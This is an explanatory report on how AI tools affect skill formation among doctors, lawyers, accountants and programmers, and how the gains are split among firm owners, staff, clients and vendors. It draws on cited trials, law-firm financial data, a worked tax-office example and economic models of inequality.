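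The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mostly have missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and a small decline could have gone unnoticed. More encouragingly, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* in the journal Endoscopy calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal".

Even if AI did weaken these doctors' attention, the result may not apply to notes or legal research. Spotting a growth on a moving image takes constant concentration, whereas a lawyer can reread a doubtful passage.

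### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help makes it harder to learn a new skill. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without using AI.

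The developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. That is a difference of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks, not 17% lower as Anthropic describes it. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, which could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check AI's work. Developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks, and probably learned from fixing them.

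How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code from the start | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
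| Began with one or two questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The developers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took slightly less time. A tax trainee could similarly ask a chatbot to explain why a relief applies before writing the letter herself. But the groups were tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone remembered a month later.

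A much larger trial found no harm from AI (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). The researchers sent each of 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Directly afterwards, everyone had to explain the cause again and answer two questions about the report, all without AI.

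Among less educated participants, AI raised scores on the main task by 1.24 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 89th. In the follow-up without AI, those who had used it still did better, but only by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 57th percentile. More educated participants showed no clear gain or loss.

The two trials tested different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people understood a new tool well enough to read code and find errors in it. Cruces and colleagues asked participants about a problem they had just dealt with. Someone whose AI assistant had found the cause could repeat it a few minutes later without being any better at solving the next problem. To measure skill, the researchers would have had to give everyone a new business problem.

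Other experiments suggest that much of the benefit disappears when people lose the tool. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI improved the writing of work emails and performance reviews, but people did no better on later tasks without it. In another, consultants with no technical training could do data analysis with AI but not after they lost access. AI had worked like an "exoskeleton", making people more capable only while they used it, and they had neither gained nor lost a skill.

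In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first alone, then with AI available on request, and then alone again. Those who asked the AI for help did worse in the last round, though some of them may have been learning more slowly anyway, since participants chose when to ask. People also asked for help more often when it cost them less, so a free chatbot that is always available may be especially tempting.

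Some evidence covers longer periods, but it concerns programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a website for programming practice and contests between 2018 and 2025. Skills grew more slowly among users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The researchers think that qualifying for such contests, where AI is banned, filters out people who have not learned to program. A bar exam without AI could do the same for lawyers, but it would not show what happens to their skills afterwards.

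*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence on working professionals is so limited. Experiments can test what people have learned but are small and short. AI companies' records cover millions of users but show only what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

The University of Minnesota's trial with law students comes closest to a test of trainees, but a single experiment cannot show what happens to a junior lawyer who uses AI every day for three years. No comparable trial seems to have given trainee doctors or accountants AI for months and then tested them without it.

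### Who accepts wrong answers?

Inexperienced people seem more likely to accept a tool's mistakes, as the less experienced accountants did in Choi and Xie's study. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, the law students who handed in work containing hallucinations had presumably either not checked those passages or not recognised the mistakes.

The accounting firm shows that experience does not fully protect people. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast X-rays missed more cancers when they expected AI support. Professionals can also trust AI too little. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, doctors often left a chatbot's good suggestions out of their plans, so simply telling them to distrust it could make their decisions worse.

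Employers increasingly expect new lawyers to check AI's work. ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports that 76% of attorneys expect law graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-written material, while only 14% expect them to be skilled at writing instructions for AI. Confirming that a case exists takes little training, but judging whether it supports the argument takes legal knowledge, which junior lawyers have traditionally gained partly by doing the research themselves.

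### Which work is worth doing by hand?

Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue in *The training crisis*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, that AI takes over the very work that has trained junior lawyers. Firms that hire fewer juniors will also train fewer, however well they teach the ones they have.

Writing medical notes can also be part of training. In *When AI Scribes Join the Team*, Knych, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out that a student who writes a note has to decide what matters and how the facts fit together, and a teacher who reads it can see where the student's reasoning went wrong. If an AI scribe writes the note, both may miss the mistake. Knych and colleagues also worry that human scribes will lose their jobs, which pay future medical students to spend time with doctors. At one medical school, a third of students had worked as scribes. The loss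 would most hurt students who cannot afford to gain experience unpaid.

But some paperwork teaches very little. A trainee who types figures from bank statements into tax returns may learn from the first ten and hardly anything from the next hundred. If AI does the later ones, she has time for harder work, provided someone gives it to her.

Senior staff could also use the time they save to teach. Knych and colleagues cite an emergency department that gave its senior doctors human scribes, after which residents reported more face-to-face teaching. AI scribes have yet to show the same benefit. In another study they cite, residents with AI scribes felt less burdened by their notes but did not spend less time on them. Doctors in general save only a modest amount of time with AI scribes.

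A lost skill also matters only if somebody still needs it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that few people suffer when automatic gearboxes make them forget how to change gear. Keeping up a skill that is no longer needed takes time away from learning something more useful.

Whether practice is worth the time depends partly on how likely the firm is to lose the tool. Suppose five accountants each spend 20 hours a year doing fixed assets by hand, a total of 700 hours over seven years. Suppose also that this practice would save the firm 2,000 hours of corrections and retraining if it lost the software. The practice is worthwhile if the chance of losing the software in that period is one in two, since the expected saving is 1,000 hours, but not if the chance is one in five, which reduces the expected saving to 400 hours.

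This calculation suits software that is nearly always right. With an LLM, a professional also needs the skill to recognise wrong answers, so losing it can do harm even if the firm always has access to the tool. As models become more accurate, that need will shrink for routine questions, but it will last longer where an error is serious or hard to spot.

A firm can cheaply check whether its staff are losing a skill they still need by having them do a few old cases each year without the tool and comparing their answers with the correct ones. The accounting firm could have discovered its problem this way years before its clients did.

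## Who keeps the value of the time saved?

Profits for the owners of large US law firms have risen rapidly while the firms adopted AI, and hourly fees have also gone up. AI may not have caused the rise in profits, because demand for law firms' services has also been unusually strong. There is less evidence on accountants, clients and software vendors. A hypothetical tax office helps show where the money can go.

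### Three outcomes for one tax office

Suppose a tax office files 400 returns a year at $500 each. Each return takes three hours of an adviser's time and two hours of an assistant's. The advisers have fixed salaries and the assistants earn $30 an hour. The owner buys an AI tool that costs $5,000 a year and cuts the time per return to 2.5 adviser hours and one assistant hour.

| Change over a year | Same fee, same clients | Fee falls by 10% | 80 new clients at the old fee |
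|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | +$7,000 | −$13,000 | +$44,600 |
| Existing clients | $0 | +$20,000 | $0 |
| Vendor's revenue | +$5,000 | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Assistants' pay | −$12,000 | −$12,000 | −$9,600 |
| Assistants' hours | −50% | −50% | −40% |
| Advisers' hours | −200 | −200 | No change |

In the first case, the owner's $7,000 and the vendor's $5,000 both come out of the assistants' pay. The advisers also have 200 free hours, which bring in no money unless somebody uses them.

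In the second case, rival offices buy the same tool and competition pushes the fee down to $450. Clients save $20,000, and the owner is worse off than before the tool existed. An owner who refused to buy it would do even worse, losing the full $20,000.

In the third case, the advisers use their free hours to serve new clients. Their 1,200 hours are now enough for 480 returns, and the extra fees make this by far the best outcome for the owner. Even if the fee also fell to $450, the owner would gain $20,600. The assistants still lose 40% of their hours. The office would need 800 returns to keep them all fully employed, and that would take two-thirds more adviser time than it has.

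### Are law firm owners getting richer because of AI?

The 100 US law firms with the highest revenue increased their combined revenue by 13.0% to $178.95 billion in 2025, according to LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* (2026). Their net income rose by 16.3%, so their profit margins grew. Profit per equity partner (a partner who owns a share of the firm) rose by 14.0% to $3.59 million. Revenue per lawyer rose by 8.7%, which implies that these firms also had about 4% more lawyers.

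Profit growth was similar in a broader group of firms. Thomson Reuters' *2026 State of the US Legal Market* (2026), written with Georgetown Law, uses financial data from 184 large and midsize firms. The average firm's profit grew by 13% in 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Thomson Reuters’ State of the US Legal Market report* (2026). Lawyers also gained, but less than the owners did. Their pay rose by more than 8%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Legal Industry Experiencing Tectonic Shift* (2026).

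Most of this growth can be explained without AI. Profit per lawyer at the 100 largest firms has risen by 53.7% since 2019, and the steep rise in hourly rates began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Thomson Reuters and Georgetown attribute the demand for legal work in 2025 to geopolitical instability, which gives companies more legal problems. Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but ‘warning signs’ loom* (2026) credits higher billing rates for much of the 14.1% rise in profits in the last quarter.

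The growth continued in 2026. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports figures from the bank Wells Fargo for more than 140 firms. Revenue rose by 12.4% and the hours lawyers worked by 4.8%, so the firms sold more hours and earned about 7% more for each one. Some of the new work comes from the AI boom, such as advising on data centres and on raising the money to build them, so a firm can profit from AI even if using it saves its lawyers no time.

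AI may still have added to profits by letting lawyers finish more work in each hour, but the published figures can't show whether it did, because they count hours and dollars instead of finished cases or contracts. In law firm statistics, "productivity" usually means hours billed per lawyer. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) reports that it fell by 0.4% in the first quarter of 2026. If a tool halved the time each contract took and the firm found no new work, productivity by this measure would fall sharply.

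The tools also cost money. LawNext's *Legal tech spending surges 9.7% as firms race to integrate AI* (2026) reports that the legal industry's technology spending probably grew faster in real terms than ever before. In early 2026, overheads grew by 8.3%, faster than hourly rates. The Law Reporters' *Rising Expenses, AI Investments Offset Strong Demand and Billing Rate Growth* (2026) lists AI among the expenses that held back profits in that quarter. By the second quarter, profits were again growing faster than revenue.

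Most of the extra work in that second quarter went to lawyers who do not own the firm. In Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), hours rose for associates and rose even more for non-equity partners, who have no share in the profits, while equity partners worked slightly less. Associates and non-equity partners bring in far more in fees than they cost, and the owners keep the difference, so large firms are so far making money by having more lawyers per owner. By contrast, Baker McKenzie and Clifford Chance have cut support staff.

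The gains are also uneven between firms. Equity partners at Latham & Watkins earned $8.65 million each in 2025, up 21.3%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Latham Generated Record $8.3 Billion in Global Revenue Last Year* (2026). But midsize firms billed fewer hours per lawyer in mid-2026 than a year earlier.

### Accountants have less profit data and more unmet demand

Tax and accounting firms worldwide had average profit margins of about 30% in 2025, and some exceeded 40%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Tax professionals are using technology, innovation, and grit to prosper* (2026). The figures come from a survey of more than 600 professionals, not audited accounts. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, they do not show that AI raised margins. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to these firms, attributes the margins to a gradual move from preparing returns to giving advice.

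The third case in the example probably fits accounting better than many other professions. Accounting firms report a chronic shortage of qualified staff, so many can sell the hours an adviser saves. But in Blue J's survey of US accountants, people who saved time with AI research described several uses for it: 50% said they finished projects or answered clients sooner, 47% improved their work-life balance, and 46% gave better advice, according to Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing*. Both clients and accountants can therefore gain even when the fee stays the same.

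In medicine, AI scribes have led to few extra appointments and slightly higher bills for insurers.

### Do clients pay less?

Clients can pay a higher hourly rate without paying more for the same work. If a law firm raises its rate by 7% and AI cuts the hours a contract takes by 6.5%, the bill stays about the same. In the tax office, $500 for three adviser hours is about $167 an hour. At that rate, the client would pay about $417 for a return that takes 2.5 hours. The owner would have to raise the rate by 20%, to $200 an hour, to keep the fee at $500.

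When a law firm bills by the hour, saving time lowers the client's bill unless the firm raises its rate. This gives the firm a reason not to save time. Hourly billing still accounts for about 90% of what clients spend on US law firms, according to AllMind AI's *Thomson Reuters' State of the US Legal Market report* (2026), a machine-written summary of the Georgetown report.

In the Blue J survey, 37% of accountants whose firms had adopted AI were considering fees based on the value of the work to the client, 30% were considering a mixture of methods, and only 2% were considering fixed fees. Another 28% planned to keep hourly billing but increase their "realization", the share of their standard charges that clients pay. These are only plans, and Brandon Allfrey of CPA.com says hourly billing is very difficult to replace.

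Clients won't necessarily benefit if firms stop billing by the hour, because a firm that charges fixed fees keeps the savings unless a competitor offers to do the work for less. The second case in the example therefore depends on clients comparing prices and being willing to switch.

Some large clients do move some of their legal work to less expensive firms. An analyst told Sloan (2025) that this was happening in the third quarter of 2025, when law firms' rates were 7.4% higher than a year earlier. *2026 State of the U.S. Legal Market* (2026), an article on the website Legal.io, adds that some work is going to companies that offer legal services without being law firms. A company can cut its bill in these ways even if no firm lowers its rates. Clients have also become slower to pay. Wells Fargo found that the value of work that law firms had not yet been paid for grew by 17.7% in the first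 half of 2026, which may mean that some clients are resisting higher bills.

A company can also use AI to do the work in-house. The Georgetown report warns law firms that their clients' legal departments could build their own AI tools. There is little sign of this so far in law firms' total hours, which are still growing, so any work that companies have taken back must be less than the new work they have sent out. The evidence is even weaker for tax. Most small US businesses that use AI have not changed what they spend on outside services.

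The best way to tell whether clients pay less would be to track the price of a finished piece of work, such as a standard employment contract or an ordinary tax return, over several years. No such figures seem to exist for professional firms that use AI.

### What do the vendors earn?

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and CoCounsel and is one of the few large vendors in both law and tax that publishes its accounts. Its third-quarter results for 2026 show steady growth (Thomson Reuters (2026)):

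| Customers | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | $788 million | +9% |
| Tax, audit and accounting professionals | $276 million | +11% |
| Companies | $544 million | +11% |
| Whole company, including the Reuters news agency | $1,833 million | +10% |

These figures cover every product, not just AI. Sales to companies grew slightly faster than sales to lawyers. That would be consistent with companies equipping their own legal and tax departments, but the difference is too small to prove much.

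Thomson Reuters has not become more profitable per dollar of sales. Its adjusted profit margin, before interest, tax and the cost of past investments, was 35.5%, down from 35.8% a year earlier. Operating profit fell by 22%, mainly because the previous year included a one-off gain from selling its stake in another business. If AI has made its products more valuable, most of the benefit has gone to customers or into the cost of running them.

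Investors expect much more from OpenEvidence, the medical search service. *OpenEvidence*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, estimates that the company's annual revenue rate rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million at the end of 2025 and $300 million in July 2026. Investors who bought shares in September valued the company at $15 billion, about 50 times that revenue, as a bet on future profits. Thomson Reuters earns more than twice as much from legal professionals in three months as OpenEvidence is thought to earn in a year.

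OpenEvidence's revenue comes from advertising. Sacra puts its highest ad prices at more than $1,000 per thousand views, far above those a rival vendor reported. Drug companies pay for the ads and have to recover the cost through sales, but the money doesn't come from doctors' savings or directly from patients.

No single vendor controls these markets yet. In medicine, Sacra lists two established competitors with more revenue than OpenEvidence: UpToDate, with about $690 million in 2025, and Doximity, with $645 million in the year to March 2026. OpenAI has also offered clinicians a free version of ChatGPT since April. In tax, Accounting Today reports that 25% of accountants with specialised AI tools had access to TaxGPT, 22% to Blue J and 17% to Accordance. General chatbots also compete with these products.

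Competition limits what a vendor can charge. In the first case of the example, the tax office would buy the tool at any price below $12,000, and in the third, below $49,600. A vendor without rivals could charge almost that much and leave the owner with very little of the gain. If several similar tools are on sale, the price should fall towards the cost of providing them. The market is more concentrated further up the supply chain, because many professional tools run on models from a handful of companies.

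### Why trials do not settle whether AI reduces inequality

In most trials, AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Lichtinger describes an experiment in which AI raised the quality of consultants' work by about 43% for low performers and 17% for their better colleagues. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten such studies. The gap between workers narrowed in seven, including one of legal work, and widened in three, including the Kenyan trial with business owners.

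But these trials measure output, not pay or hiring. Economists use models to link output to pay and jobs, and the models give different results because they are based on different assumptions.

### A model in which pay becomes more equal

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models a US labour market in which each worker has five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Workers choose occupations, learn on the job and can switch at a cost. Althoff and Reichardt estimated these patterns from a survey that has followed Americans since 1979, then used LLMs to rate how AI could change each task.

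In the model, AI can speed up a task for everyone who does it, take it over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. Workers' skills and the skills a task requires are both rated from 1 to 7, and a worker who falls one point short in one skill is 4.3% less productive at the task. Suppose drafting a client letter requires a verbal skill of 5 and an assistant has 4. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the assistant's disadvantage disappears, while an adviser who already had a 5 gains nothing. The assistant can now compete for better-paid work that includes such letters.

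With moderate progress in AI, average wages rise by 28% in the long run, though wages at the very top hardly rise, and the 90–10 wage ratio falls by 24%. This ratio divides the wage of a worker who earns more than 90% of the others by the wage of one who earns more than only 10%. If these two workers started at $60 and $15 an hour, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 3.

Inequality falls in Althoff and Reichardt's model because of simplification, and it rises slightly when they remove that effect. The idea of simplification comes from the trials in which weaker workers gained most, so the model does not independently confirm that AI reduces inequality. It shows what would happen if those findings applied across the economy and people could move into the jobs that AI had made easier. Licensing can block such moves, since an assistant who becomes very good at legal drafting still cannot practise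 as a lawyer without qualifying.

In the model, total pay falls in office and administrative support, which includes bookkeepers and secretaries, and in business and financial operations, which includes accountants. Legal occupations gain less than most. For doctors and similar health professionals, total pay rises by 41%.

The size of the average gain is also uncertain. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that putting AI to use currently costs between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for people who learn most slowly. With these costs included, the wage ratio still fell by 15%, but average wages rose by only 0.3%, though the researchers expect adoption to become cheaper. Stanford's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world* (2026) highlights lifetime gains of 15% to 45% and says that slower adoption does not undo the equalising effect, but it leaves out the 0.3%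 figure. In January, an earlier version of the paper put the average gain at 21%, as Fox Business' *AI raises average wages by 21% and substantially reduces' wage inequality* reported, so the estimates are sensitive to how the researchers set up the model.

Most importantly for the division of gains, the model assumes that competition makes employers pay workers the full value of what they add, so any increase in that value automatically raises pay. The Danish records show no such effect on pay by the end of 2024. The model also leaves out unemployment and the income of business owners and investors, so wages could become more equal, as it predicts, while owners received a growing share of all income.

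A simpler model by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle shows similar but smaller effects. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* reports that LLMs raise real income by about 8.7% in this model, and slightly more for people who did not finish high school. Workers in administrative services are among those who gain least. If changing occupation is hard enough, wages in the most affected occupations can fall even though the economy as a whole gains.

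### A model in which the gap narrows and then widens

Benzell and Myers consider what happens as a tool keeps improving. In their basic model, a job has two tasks and AI can do one of them. Workers hand over that task once AI does it better than they do.

Suppose a tax adviser's job consists of drafting documents and advising clients, and output is the square root of the product of the adviser's skill levels in the two tasks. A junior adviser has a skill level of 1 in drafting and 4 in advising, while a senior has 4 in drafting and 9 in advising.

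| AI's drafting skill | Junior's output | Senior's output | Difference | Senior's output divided by junior's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |

At first only the junior benefits, because AI drafts no better than the senior does. Once AI drafts better than both, their drafts are equally good, but each further improvement adds more to the senior's output because the senior gives better advice. The gap in output then grows again and eventually exceeds what it was without AI. A trial conducted before that point would correctly find that AI reduces inequality, but its result could be a poor guide to the effect of a later model.

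The result holds only if there is a task that AI cannot do and that the stronger worker does better. If AI became better than both advisers at advising too, the difference would disappear. The better adviser must also be the better drafter. Benzell and Myers checked whether such skills go together using the school test scores of 1,618 Americans. Mathematical and verbal scores were positively correlated in every industry and occupation, but less strongly than usual in legal services. Within a single firm, the best adviser might be a poor drafter, since firms tend to hire people of similar overall ability. Better AI drafting could then widen the gap from the start.

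Part of the disagreement is that Benzell and Myers look at the difference in output, while Althoff and Reichardt look at the ratio of wages. In the table, the difference more than doubles after its low point, but the ratio stays at 1.5. The ratio would rise too if good drafting did less to make up for poor advice. Benzell and Myers also assume that nobody changes jobs, while the equalising effect in Althoff and Reichardt's model comes partly from people moving to better jobs.

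AI can increase or reduce inequality even when it replaces no one. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), the effect depends partly on how many people know how to use AI well. The more people who do, the less AI widens wage gaps.

### Few winners and many losers?

Pessimists can accept that AI makes workers more equal in skill and still expect most of them to lose. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) sets out this argument in a model. AI gives everyone the same good first draft, so drafting skill becomes less scarce and employers have less reason to pay extra for it. Value moves to things AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power, established client networks and well-organised firms. A few companies and their owners hold most of these, so income becomes more concentrated.

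The argument is stronger because professional firms are hiring fewer beginners and cutting support staff without lowering fees, while partners' profits grow. Support staff who earn more than others with similar qualifications, such as executive assistants at large firms, may be especially vulnerable. MIT's *Study*, an article on US automation since 1980, reports that firms have often automated the work of people with this pay advantage.

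The best reply is that anyone can buy most of what AI offers. If a two-person tax office can rent the same model as a global firm, owning the firm gives less of an advantage, and competition should eventually turn high profits into lower fees. That would spread the gains widely, because there are far more clients than partners. Lichtinger also argues that AI can weaken the barriers that protect highly paid professionals, which would lower their pay relative to others'. Chen and Meng accept much of this. In their model, inequality rises when companies keep the best AI to themselves, and it can fall when anyone can buy it. They present this as a mechanism and don't predict which of the two will happen.

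The evidence covers some steps of the pessimistic argument much better than others:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI makes workers' output more equal | Most trials support it for a single task, but not for whole jobs |
| Firms need fewer beginners and support staff | Hiring and support jobs have fallen, but AI's share of the fall is uncertain |
| Employees' pay does not rise with their productivity | Danish records to the end of 2024 show no clear effect on pay |
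| Owners' profits rise | Law firms' accounts show large increases, but not how much comes from AI |
| Clients do not get lower prices | Hourly rates have risen, but prices for finished work are missing |
| Vendors take a growing share | Revenue is growing, but Thomson Reuters' profit margin is not |
| Value moves from skills to data and computing power | Only models show this so far |

The pessimists are right that fees show no clear sign of falling, and the optimists are relying on competition that may take years to lower them. But law firms' large profits are weak evidence for the pessimists, because most of the growth comes from selling more hours at higher rates, a trend that began before these firms had chatbots. Researchers could compare the prices for standard work, profits and payrolls of firms that adopt AI with those of similar firms that do not. The first case of the tax office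 would fit if the adopters' profits rose while their prices stayed the same and their payrolls shrank, and the second would fit if prices fell at both kinds of firm.
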